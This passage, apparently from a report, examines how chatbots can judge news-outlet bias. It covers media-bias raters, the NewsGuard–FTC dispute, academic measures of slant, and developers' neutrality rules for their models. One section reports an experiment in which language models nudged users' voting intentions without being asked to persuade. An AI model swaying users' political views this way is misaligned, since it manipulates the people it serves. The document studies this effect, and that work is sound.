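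Media Bias Fact Check also gives news reporting less weight than many users would expect. If a newspaper scored +5 on economic ideology, social values and editorials, perfectly balanced news reporting would lower its total only from 5 to 4.25, moving it from "Right" to "Right-Center".

Groseclose and Milyo, by contrast, found the Journal's news pages liberal. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Journal could therefore be told that it leans right, is centrist or leans left, and a respectable source would support each answer. The chatbot can prevent most of this confusion by saying which pages the rater judged and when.

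### How far the raters agree

Raters agree well on how reliable news outlets are. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found that they generally correlated highly. Broniatowski and colleagues (2022), who studied COVID-19 posts on Twitter and Facebook, found a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of Media Bias Fact Check and NewsGuard, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

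These figures do not show that raters agree equally well about lean. There is some evidence from within one company, Ad Fontes. In Poynter, Otero reports that its analysts from the left, right and centre reached highly consistent scores for both bias and reliability, and the company puts the standard deviation between analysts at about three points, which is small on an 84-point scale. But the analysts share a rulebook and can revise their scores after hearing each other's reasons, so if the figure comes from the revised scores, it overstates how much they would agree if they scored independently. The AllSides reviewers who judged The Bulwark did work independently and still agreed on the direction, as did most of the ordinary readers in Media Bias Research's study when they judged the ideology of articles. Raters may well agree strongly about the direction of openly partisan outlets, but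 a small difference in method can move a newspaper near the centre into another category.

Agreement among raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater's score is *q* + *s* + *e*, where *q* is the outlet's true quality, *s* is an error that all raters share and *e* is the rater's own error, and the three are unrelated. The correlation between two raters is then (var *q* + var *s*) / (var *q* + var *s* + var *e*), where "var" stands for variance, a measure of spread. The correlation is 0.8 whether the variances of *q*, *s* and *e* are 8, 0 and 2 or 5, 3 and 2, but true quality accounts for 80% of the variation in each rater's scores in the first case and only 50% in the second. A user who knows only the correlation can't tell which case describes the raters.

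The raters are linked in several ways, so they probably share some errors. AllSides considers outside data before it settles a rating, so it may agree with another rater partly because of what it has read. Media Bias Fact Check depends mainly on outside fact-checkers, and any rater who consults the same fact checks will also be affected by the fact-checkers' choices about which claims to examine. The raters also assess one another. UNC's *Methods and Data*, a description of a University of North Carolina project, cites NewsGuard's score of 100 out of 100 for Media Bias Fact Check as a credential.

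NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check also reward many of the same practices. Disclosures about owners, authors and the like are worth 25 of NewsGuard's 100 points, and transparency is 25% of Media Bias Fact Check's factual score. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore reflect whether outlets make these disclosures, not how accurate their reporting is. The disclosures are useful to readers, but an outlet can name its owner and still get its facts wrong.

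### Complaints from the right and the left

The loudest objections to NewsGuard have come from conservatives. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that several right-of-centre critics accuse it of favouring traditional newspapers over conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this, saying that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, since an unfair rater would also get them. Apolitical criteria are a better defence, but the people who apply them can still be more forgiving to newspapers they respect. A fair test would give NewsGuard's staff comparable errors from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, with the names removed, and compare the marks.

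People on the left more often complain that bias charts create a false balance by presenting two sides as equivalent when the evidence favours one. Two research librarians, Benjes-Small and Elwood (2021), argued in *Complex or Clickbait?* that Ad Fontes' chart suggests a false equivalence between left and right and treats the political centre as free of bias. Otero and colleagues answer that the midpoint is not meant to be the best or most valid position, and that they avoid the labels "neutral" and "unbiased" because all content has some bias. This is a sound defence of the bias scale, but it fits less well with Ad Fontes' badge, which an outlet can earn only if it is close enough to the middle.

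AllSides and Ad Fontes try to answer charges of partisanship by balancing their panels. Ad Fontes asks analysts for their views on 23 topics, from gun rights to taxation, and has colleagues check how the analysts classify themselves. A balanced panel should cancel errors that run in opposite directions, but it cannot cancel errors that its left-wing and right-wing members share. Ad Fontes' analysts have more in common than their politics would suggest, since most have a degree and half have a graduate degree. Balance is still a real safeguard, and neither Media Bias Fact Check, where one editor has the final word, nor NewsGuard describes an equivalent safeguard for each rating.

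Some critics think political lean is the wrong thing to rate. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at Poynter, said that the quality of reporting and editing matters too, and that rating local news for bias makes little sense because local outlets serve communities with different politics (Poynter, 2021).

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The conservative complaint has become a legal dispute. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had accused NewsGuard in late 2024 of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, and had said that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass.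 The FTC's formal concern was collusion among advertising agencies, which FTC (2025) alleged had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain websites. This could reduce those publishers' revenue and force them to produce less.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. It also argued that the agency's condition on the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) cites a Supreme Court ruling that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

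In April the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying that a settlement with three other advertising companies had resolved the matter. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that these companies cannot consider an outlet's political or ideological viewpoint when they buy advertising, unless a client tells them to. NewsGuard said the settlement made its position worse. A judge then denied a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) covers the latest step, a hearing on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused.

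The courts are considering free speech and a government agency's powers, and they can rule on these without deciding whether NewsGuard scores conservative outlets fairly. A chatbot should therefore not cite the investigation as evidence that the ratings are biased, or its withdrawal as evidence that they are sound.

### What an AI may call expert consensus

*Media Bias by the Numbers* (2013), a review of the academic work by the political communication researcher Tim Groeling, found that scholars had struggled to reach a consensus on media bias. One reason is that Groseclose and Milyo define bias differently from Mullainathan and Shleifer. Academic indexes of slant add further baselines. Groeling nevertheless praised the stated methods of AllSides and Ad Fontes when Poynter asked him about them in 2021. His praise does not mean that he accepts every score they produce or thinks scholars agree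 about media bias.

An AI is most justified in claiming a consensus when it calls a website unreliable, if several raters have examined the site and their reasons include false claims, not just missing disclosures. It can also report agreement on which way an outlet leans if raters with different baselines have recently judged the same pages. Even then, "AllSides and Ad Fontes both place this outlet on the left" is better than "experts agree", because a user can look up the two ratings and see how the companies made them.

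If asked whether the New York Times is biased, a chatbot could say that Ad Fontes rates the paper as leaning left, largely because of its opinion section. It should not say that experts agree the Times is biased.

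## Answering with measurements of slant

A chatbot asked about the New York Times could also cite a measurement of its slant. In 2013, raters who could not see the paper's name found its political articles slightly kinder to Democrats than to Republicans. Researchers have measured slant by counting the policy groups that journalists cite, counting partisan phrases, and having people or language models rate articles.

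### Why cite a measurement

A published method, like a rater's published criteria, lets critics find the step that went wrong. In an early version of their article, Groseclose and Milyo gave about equal attention to the number of times policy groups were cited and the number of sentences in those citations. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg noticed that the sentence count made the little-known Alexis de Tocqueville Institute the 13th most cited group in Congress. It ranked 58th by number of citations. Groseclose and Milyo credit Nunberg with spotting the problem, and they based their published conclusions on the citation count.

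Other researchers can also repeat a measurement on newer articles, which matters when the best-known scores are more than twenty years old.

Measurements also sometimes contradict common opinion. Conservatives often name NPR as a flagrant case of liberal bias. But Groseclose and Milyo, who concluded that most of the American media lean left, found that NPR's *Morning Edition* hardly differed from *Time* or *Newsweek* and was well to the right of the New York Times. Terry Anderson, who ran a moderately right-leaning research centre, told them that NPR's interviewers had been "nothing but fair". The Drudge Report, a website with a conservative reputation, scored left of centre because the method counted citations in articles from other outlets that the site linked to. Only five of the 311 citations came from Matt Drudge's own reports. A chatbot that quoted the score without this detail would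 mislead people about Drudge.

### Counting citations of policy groups

Groseclose and Milyo started from a list of 200 prominent think tanks and campaign groups. They and their assistants searched the Congressional Record, the official record of debates, for members of Congress who cited one of these groups between 1993 and 2002. They then searched the news content of 20 outlets for the same groups. They wanted only passages where the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert, so they left out those that attacked a group or gave it a label such as "conservative". Because coding the passages took some judgment, they chose assistants so that supporters of Al Gore coded about half the data and supporters of George W. Bush coded the other half.

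Groseclose and Milyo did not have to decide for themselves whether a think tank is liberal, because they could infer it from the voting records of the legislators who cited it. They measured those records with adjusted ADA scores, which run from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, compiles the original ratings, and Groseclose and two colleagues had already adjusted them to be comparable across years and chambers. The average Republican scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3. Legislators who cited the Heritage Foundation averaged 20.0, those who cited the Brookings Institution 53.3, and those who cited the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities 88.3.

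A single issue can distort these averages. Legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union averaged 49.8, which makes the group look centrist. It had opposed a campaign finance bill that conservatives also disliked, and Republican senator Mitch McConnell alone made more than an eighth of the citations. Leaving the group out barely changed the outlets' scores.

A model then turns citation habits into scores. For a speaker with score *x*, the chance that a citation goes to group *j* is

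P(*j*) = exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The number *b*ⱼ describes the group's ideological appeal. The higher it is, the more a speaker prefers that group as the speaker becomes more liberal. The number *a*ⱼ covers everything else that attracts citations, such as a name for careful research. For legislators, *x* is known, so their speeches show what *a* and *b* must be for each group. For a newspaper, *x* is the unknown, and the method looks for the score that best fits the paper's mix of citations.

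The estimate of *b* is 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, and 0.038 for Brookings. Dividing one group's probability by the other's cancels the sum, so the odds of citing Brookings rather than AEI grow in proportion to exp(0.012*x*). Moving from a score of 20 to a score of 80 multiplies those odds by exp(0.012 × 60), or about 2.05. If a legislator at 20 cited the two equally often, one at 80 would cite Brookings about twice as often as AEI. A newspaper with that two-to-one ratio would score 80, and one with a ratio of 1.43 would score 50. The full model uses 44 separate groups and six bundles of less prominent ones, so a score doesn't depend on one pair alone.

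These are the results for 12 of the 20 outlets:

| Outlet (news content only) | Score | Standard error | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 85.1 | 3.9 | January–May 2002 |
| New York Times | 73.7 | 1.6 | July 2001–May 2002 |
| CBS Evening News | 73.7 | 1.6 | 1990–2003 |
| Los Angeles Times | 70.0 | 2.2 | June–December 2002 |
| Washington Post | 66.6 | 2.5 | January–May 2002 |
| NPR *Morning Edition* | 66.3 | 1.0 | 1992–2003 |
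| USA Today | 63.4 | 2.7 | January–September 2002 |
| ABC World News Tonight | 61.0 | 1.7 | 1994–2003 |
| CNN *NewsNight* | 56.0 | 4.1 | 2001–2004 |
| PBS *NewsHour* | 55.8 | 2.3 | 1999–2003 |
| Fox News *Special Report* | 39.7 | 1.9 | 1998–2003 |
| Washington Times | 35.4 | 2.7 | January–May 2002 |

Groseclose and Milyo put the average American voter at 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets scored higher. The standard error shows how much a score would typically vary by chance. CNN's programme was close enough to the centre that the difference could be due to chance, while the New York Times was clearly to the left. But the standard errors are reliable only if the model is right.

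Groseclose and Milyo have a good answer to the common objection that the list of groups must tilt one way or the other. Too many conservative groups on the list would increase the conservative citations they found in both newspapers and Congress, and the method only compares the two. They liken it to studying how arm length depends on height. A sample with too many tall people would still show that arm length is about half of height.

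### Do reporters cite groups for the same reasons as politicians?

The model assumes that a journalist and a legislator with the same politics would cite the same groups equally often. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, argues that they might not. Politicians mostly want support for their own views, but reporters also need people who know the subject. A reporter might ask the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities to explain a tax rule without calling Heritage for the other side. Few readers would expect a story about racism to balance a quote from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. If more recognised experts work at liberal groups, the method will count a preference for expertise as liberal slant.

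In the Brookings example, suppose a newspaper's politics are at 50, but its reporters value research and so cite Brookings 43% more often, relative to AEI, than a legislator at 50 would. On that pair alone, the newspaper would score 80.

Groseclose and Milyo reply that the error could run in either direction. If the conservative groups on the list do better research, reporters who care about quality will make their papers look too conservative. They also tried to control for quality, using three signs that an organisation is scholarly: it does not invite the public to join, it employs "fellows" or researchers, and its headquarters are not on K Street, the Washington street known for its lobbying firms. These controls changed the average score by at most three points. Nyhan answers that several conservative think tanks have copied the outward signs of scholarship without the commitment to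 it. The three signs put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same class as RAND.

The raw counts support Nyhan's doubt about the assumption, but they don't clearly support his suggestion about which way it skews the results. The 20 outlets cited Brookings 1,392 times and AEI 382 times, while members of Congress cited them 320 and 154 times. The outlets cited the National Taxpayers Union, a conservative campaign group, only 63 times, compared with 566 in Congress. But they also cited the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Nyhan's own example, less often than Congress did, 115 times to 224. Journalists apparently favor some research institutes more than politicians do, on both the right and the left.

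Nyhan has two further objections. Heritage works hard to influence legislators, and if it succeeds, Congress will cite it more than the press does. The method would then count Heritage's success as media bias. The timing of the New York Times sample could also matter, since most of it comes from after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reporters often quoted Bush administration officials in those months, and they might balance an official with someone from Amnesty International. The method counts citations of policy groups such as Amnesty but not of officials, so a balanced article would move the paper's score to the left.

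The same flaw can hide a liberal slant. Groseclose and Milyo report an objection from the economists John Lott and Kevin Hassett, who say that New York Times stories on gun laws quote academics in favour of gun control and the National Rifle Association against it. Academics are not on the list, so only the association would count, and the Times would look more conservative than it is.

A preference for expertise that all newsrooms share would push their scores in the same direction, so it would distort an outlet's distance from the centre more than the gap between two outlets. A chatbot therefore has stronger evidence for saying that the New York Times cited a more liberal mix of groups than Fox's *Special Report* did than for saying how far either stood from the average voter.

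### Counting partisan phrases

Nyhan recommends word choice as a better starting point. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the language of 433 American daily newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. In 2005, congressional Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often.

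Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to find such phrases in the Congressional Record for 2005. It removed very common words and word endings, and counted how often each party used every phrase of two or three words. They then dropped phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and very common ones that reveal little about politics, such as "third quarter". They kept only two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000.

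For each phrase that remained, they calculated a statistic called chi-squared:

χ² = (*rD* − *dR*)² / [(*r* + *d*)(*r* + *R*)(*d* + *D*)(*R* + *D*)]

Here *r* and *d* are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *R* and *D* are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. If the phrase makes up the same share of each party's speech, the result is zero. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

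Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 1,000 phrases with the highest values, 500 of each length. The Republican phrases include "illegal aliens", "tax relief" and "personal accounts", and the Democratic phrases include "minimum wage", "tax breaks" and "private accounts". Some of these differences were deliberate. In a 2005 memo about changes to Social Security, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts".

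Two regressions, which fit straight lines to data, turn the counts into a score. In the first, Gentzkow and Shapiro related each phrase's share of a legislator's partisan vocabulary to the share of the legislator's constituents who voted for Bush in 2004. This gave every phrase an intercept *a* and a slope *b*. In the second, they looked for the Bush share that would best explain a newspaper's use of all 1,000 phrases. If *f* is a phrase's share in the newspaper, the answer is

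slant = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) / Σ *b*²

In an invented example with two phrases, the first accounts for 1 + 4*y* of every thousand partisan phrases a legislator uses and the second for 5 − 2*y*, where *y* is the Bush share. In a newspaper, the figures are 3.2 and 4.2. The first phrase alone implies a *y* of 0.55, and the second implies 0.40. The formula gives more weight to the first because it separates the parties more sharply: (4 × 2.2 + 2 × 0.8) / (16 + 4) = 0.52. The newspaper therefore writes like a legislator whose constituents gave Bush 52% of the vote.

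The scores for individual papers are rough. Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their formula to members of Congress, whose politics they already knew, and found a correlation of 0.61 between the estimates and the truth. The square of 0.61 is 0.37, so if newspapers' scores are as noisy as politicians', 63% of the variation among them is noise. A chatbot should not use a slightly higher score to claim that one paper leans further right than another.

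A phrase may also mean something different in a newspaper than in Congress. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, got a score more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of its count came from the phrase "African American", which in Congress strongly suggests a liberal speaker. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out, but smaller errors of this kind may affect the newspapers they kept.

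Phrases from Congress work even less well for measuring slant on television. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, trained a similar model on congressional speeches. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with the legislators' politics but at only 0.225 with people's ratings of television news.

The counts also include words that aren't the reporters' own. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to exclude opinion articles, but when they checked seven of the phrases by hand, about 71% of the matches were in news stories the papers had produced themselves, and most of the rest were in opinion pieces. For "death tax", half the matches were clearly or possibly opinion, and 36% were inside quotations. A newspaper that quotes a senator saying "death tax" has still chosen which senator to quote, but it hasn't adopted the phrase.

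### Readers and owners

Gentzkow and Shapiro mainly wanted to know why newspapers differ in slant. They found that newspapers in Republican areas use more Republican language, and that readers' politics explain about 20% of the variation in measured slant. Ownership explains about 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The slants of papers with the same owner have a correlation of 0.29, partly because companies tend to own papers in similar places. When Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for each paper's state and how its area voted, the correlation fell to 0.09. They also looked at three changes of ownership between 2000 and 2005 and found no clear sign that the papers moved toward the slant of their new owners' other papers.

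Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether the link between readers' politics and slant arises because Republican newspapers make their readers Republican. They used church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how an area votes but which a newspaper's wording is unlikely to affect, and the link stayed about the same. Readers' politics account for 20% of the variation in slant, but if 63% of that variation is noise, they account for more than half of the 37% that is real.

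These results are useful when someone asks whether a local paper leans right because a conservative company owns it. At least in 2005, readers' politics were usually a better guide to a paper's slant than its owner's politics. The results are weaker evidence about a national network such as CBS after a change of owner, or about a topic that affects the owner's finances. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research showing that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. They also warn that owners may matter more in countries with less press freedom.

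Their index compares newspapers with one another and contains no standard of unbiased reporting. They found that the average paper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money. This suggests that papers in general were giving readers the slant they wanted, which is different from giving them the facts.

### Asking people to rate articles

Most political articles cite no policy group and contain little partisan language, so counts of either depend on an unusual minority of articles. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) had people read the articles instead. They collected 803,146 articles published online in 2013 by 13 major news outlets and two political blogs, and used a program to pick out the 14% about American politics. They then recruited 749 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 10,502 of these political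 articles. Articles with more readers were more likely to be chosen.

Two people rated each article. Only one could see which outlet had published it, and the main results use only the other person's ratings. Both rated how positive or negative the article was toward Democrats, and separately toward Republicans, on a five-point scale. Averaging the two answers gives a score from −1 (favourable to Democrats, hostile to Republicans) to 1 (the reverse). An article that is neutral about Republicans and "somewhat negative" about Democrats scores 0.25.

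The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. The two blogs were further from zero, with Daily Kos at −0.24 and Breitbart at 0.17. Changing one answer by one step changes an article's score by 0.25, which is more than the gap between the Times and Fox averages.

The gap is so small partly because raters found most of the articles neutral. About 20% of the New York Times' news articles leaned left, 10% leaned right and 70% leaned neither way. Opinion articles were much more partisan. Fox's opinion articles averaged 0.28, compared with 0.03 for its news articles. If someone asks whether Fox News is biased, a chatbot could say that in 2013 its website's opinion articles clearly favoured Republicans while its news reports were close to neutral. It should not extend this to Fox's television programmes, which the raters did not watch.

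Outlets leaned by criticising one party more, rather than by praising the other. Almost every outlet portrayed both parties negatively on average. Right-leaning outlets treated Republicans much as centrist outlets did but were harsher on Democrats, and left-leaning outlets did the opposite. This counts against Gelman's impression that open attacks are mainly a Republican method.

The New York Times and Fox News differed less in their choice of topics than many critics would expect. Their shares of coverage across 14 topics had a correlation of 0.83. Only two topics, scandals involving Democrats and scandals involving Republicans, showed a statistically significant link between an outlet's lean and how much it covered them. Scandals involving Democrats made up 4% of political articles in the Times and almost 10% at Fox, while those involving Republicans made up 4% in the Times and 1.5% at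 Fox.

The ratings seem sound. Raters gave similar scores whether or not they saw the outlet's name, and their own party had no visible effect. The questions are a bigger weakness, because an article that argues for a higher minimum wage without saying anything good or bad about either party would score zero. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that 2013 had no presidential or midterm election, and that coverage might have been more partisan in a year that did.

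Their topics are also broad. Two outlets could devote the same share of articles to the economy while one reported tax audits of the poor and the other reported wasteful spending on opera houses. Choosing similar topics does not show that outlets chose similar facts.

### Audiences, editorials, headlines and story choice

Some researchers infer an outlet's position from the politics of its audience. Budak and colleagues consider the resulting ranking sensible, but they point out that it doesn't measure how far apart the outlets are. If two newspapers stood at 49 and 51 on a 100-point scale, and readers always chose the one closer to their own views, everyone below 50 would read the first and everyone above 50 the second. The audiences would look completely divided even though the newspapers were almost identical.

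A related method for television measures slant by guests' campaign donations. It shows which party's donors got airtime, but it counts a hostile interview with a Republican donor the same as a friendly one.

Editorials take explicit positions, which makes them easier to measure than news. Ho and Quinn (2008) used 1,500 editorials about Supreme Court cases to place newspapers on an ideological scale. Scores like these are good evidence about a paper's opinion pages, but a user who asks about its reporting needs different evidence.

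Lott and Hassett measured slant in headlines about the economy. On a day when the government announces strong growth, one paper may print "GDP Rises 5 Percent" and another "GDP Growth Less Than Expected". According to Groseclose and Milyo, Lott and Hassett found that, after accounting for the official figures, nine of ten major newspapers were more likely to run negative headlines under a Republican president. Lott and Hassett's baseline is the state of the economy rather than the centre of Congress, so their measure is closer to what people mean by accuracy. But a gloomy headline can be fair for a reason the official figures don't capture, such as growth that fell short of forecasts.

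Baum and Groeling (2008) measured story choice using stories from Reuters and the Associated Press, which offer the same material to many outlets. They had 40 students rate the stories and then checked which outlets published them. Puglisi and Snyder (2011) found that newspapers' coverage of political scandals varied with the candidates the papers endorsed. James Hamilton compared how often television networks reported the congressional votes that liberal and conservative groups had chosen for their scorecards. From 1969 to 1998, all three networks reported more of the liberal group's votes, and CBS did so by the widest margin. This is evidence that the networks differed, though the liberal group's votes may also have been more newsworthy.

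### Language models as raters

Human raters are too slow to read everything a broadcaster puts out. Dutta and colleagues used language models to score 408,464 television news episodes that six American stations aired from January 2013 to March 2025. They split the transcripts into passages of about 800 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86,131 passages from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and a smaller program trained to imitate those scores rated the other 3.4 million. The scale runs in the opposite direction to the adjusted ADA score.

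Fox News' typical monthly score ranged from 68 to 81 over the period, while MSNBC's ranged from 50 down to 27. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed within half a point of 50. They used less partisan language on every topic and spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and on subjects outside the study's list of political topics. Programmes on the same station could differ widely. On Fox, *Hannity* scored 84.6 and *Special Report* scored 68.1.

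Fox leaned conservative more consistently than MSNBC leaned liberal, so the scores do not support the common description of MSNBC as Fox's mirror image. More than 90% of Fox episodes were clearly conservative, while about 55% of MSNBC episodes and 30% of CNN episodes were clearly liberal. MSNBC and CNN moved left when a Republican was president and back toward the centre under a Democrat, whereas Fox moved further right after each election. Fox supported Republican views (69.8% of passages) more often than it criticised Democratic ones (61.6%), whereas MSNBC criticised Republican views (52.5%) more often than it supported Democratic ones (39.3%).

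Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three trained research assistants on 250 passages. The correlation was 0.92, and the model agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. Its correlation with labels from another research team was lower, at 0.80.

It made more errors when it had to say how a passage was partisan. Dutta and colleagues asked it to mark eight features, such as blaming Democrats or using inflammatory language. Depending on the feature, 11% to 21% of the passages it marked were wrong by the assistants' standard, and it missed 18% to 39% of the passages the assistants had marked. The figures above for support and criticism are therefore less exact than they look.

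GPT-4o may lean left, and so may university research assistants. Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis on part of the data with four other models, including xAI's Grok, which other researchers have described as conservative. The models used the scale differently, but the main findings held with all of them. This is good evidence that the findings do not come from the politics of one company's model.

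The evidence is less conclusive about whether Fox is further from neutral than MSNBC, because that depends on where neutral is. From 2017 to 2020, Fox averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3. If neutral were at 54.6 instead of 50, the two would be equally far from it. All the models learned from much of the same text, so they could share an error of this size. The finding that MSNBC moved 11.8 points to the left after the 2016 election does not depend on where neutral is.

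Transcripts also often contain the names of hosts and programmes, and unless someone removes them, a language model could score the reputation of *Hannity* instead of the words in the passage. Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores matched people's just as well on passages broadcast after its training data ended. This shows that it had not memorised the passages, but its training data would still have included information about Sean Hannity. Budak and colleagues' design, in which some raters never see the outlet's name, would be a better test.

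*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website on which language models label the topic, tone and political lean of articles from ten large publishers. Users can see how an outlet's lean varies between subjects and over time, which a single label for the outlet would hide. People check the labels by reading the model's answer and judging whether it is reasonable. Checkers who see the answer first may accept one they would not have given themselves, so this check probably finds fewer errors than independent ratings would.

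Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, collected separate human labels for news articles. Of the models they tested, GPT agreed most with these labels, but people and models still differed systematically in how they labelled slant. Averaging over thousands of articles does not remove such differences, so they matter more than occasional mistakes.

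## Setting out the views without a verdict

If language models and people label slant differently, a chatbot might do better to leave out its own judgment. If a user asked about the New York Times, it could explain that many conservatives think the paper favours Democrats, that some critics on the left care more about who owns the press, and that researchers get different results because they use different baselines. The user would then decide whether the paper is biased.

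### The case for leaving judgment to the user

Columnists who misjudge rival newspapers err in different directions, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If it wrongly told ten million people that a newspaper leaned left and persuaded one in fifty of them, 200,000 people would come to hold the same false belief.

There is some evidence that chatbots can move opinion like this. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people discuss politics with several language models. People of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone but had asked them to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the result applies more to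 chatbots that offer opinions than to those that don't. The experiment also measured support for a candidate, and opinions about newspapers may be easier or harder to change.

Developers can't be sure which way a chatbot's judgments err, either. Stray cites political quizzes that place most models on the libertarian left. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning and recognised far-left content more accurately than far-right content (19.2% against 2.0%). By Hamilton's reasoning about human audiences, a left-leaning model should make the opposite mistake and see neutral articles as conservative, so a model's politics don't reliably show which way it will err.

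A third argument is that users can reason for themselves. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the company's aim as helping people explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer. This argument is strongest where the disagreement is about what "biased" means. Evidence can't settle whether a user should care more about a newspaper's distance from the centre of Congress or its distance from the facts, and it's usually unclear which one the user has in mind. Users who see the competing arguments can also notice when the chatbot has got one of them wrong, while a bare verdict gives them no reasoning to check.

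### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for model behavior, says that a model should rely on evidence from reliable sources when answering a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat. For most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the considerations without taking a stance.

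"Is the New York Times biased?" is partly a question of fact and partly one of judgment. How often the paper cites liberal policy groups is a factual matter, but facts alone can't settle whether the centre of Congress is the right baseline. A model that followed OpenAI's rules closely would state the measurement plainly and present the choice of baseline as open.

Several other rules limit how far a model can use neutrality to avoid a question. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda, and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying. It also forbids "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. OpenAI's fairness rule requires models to apply the same standards to similar cases. In its example, a mathematical proof should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.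 By the same logic, an article should get the same slant rating whether Fox News or CNN published it.

One of the rulebook's examples concerns an institution, though not a news outlet. A user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. OpenAI approves an answer explaining that these councils of elders make decisions that local people trust, and that some of their rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. It rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace them. The example allows a model to report criticism of an institution but discourages it from volunteering advice on the institution's future. It gives less guidance for cases where the user asks for a judgment.

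OpenAI has revised the rulebook since that October 2025 version, adding principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default, which users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but other companies that build on its models have more freedom. A partisan website could instruct its chatbot to call rival outlets biased, and visitors might not know.

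Anthropic's rules for its model Claude are similar. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the general aim that Claude be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the rules for politics. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". It should also be able to describe each side's view in terms that side would accept.

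These rules allow a verdict on a newspaper. A user who asks whether the Times leans left is asking for a judgment, and on some questions, such as whether the Wall Street Journal's editorials are conservative, there is a consensus. But one of the character traits Anthropic has trained Claude toward is answering so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. In the United States, "the Times leans left" sounds like something a conservative would say, and "Fox leans right" like something a liberal would. A model could satisfy the trait by making both statements when the evidence supports them, or by avoiding both.

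xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given its chatbot Grok instructions about the media itself. It put them in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that one update had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Two months later, in July 2025, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". This comes close to answering the user's question in advance. It covers opinions and not factual reports, and it applies to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets alike, but for that reason it can't help Grok tell them apart.

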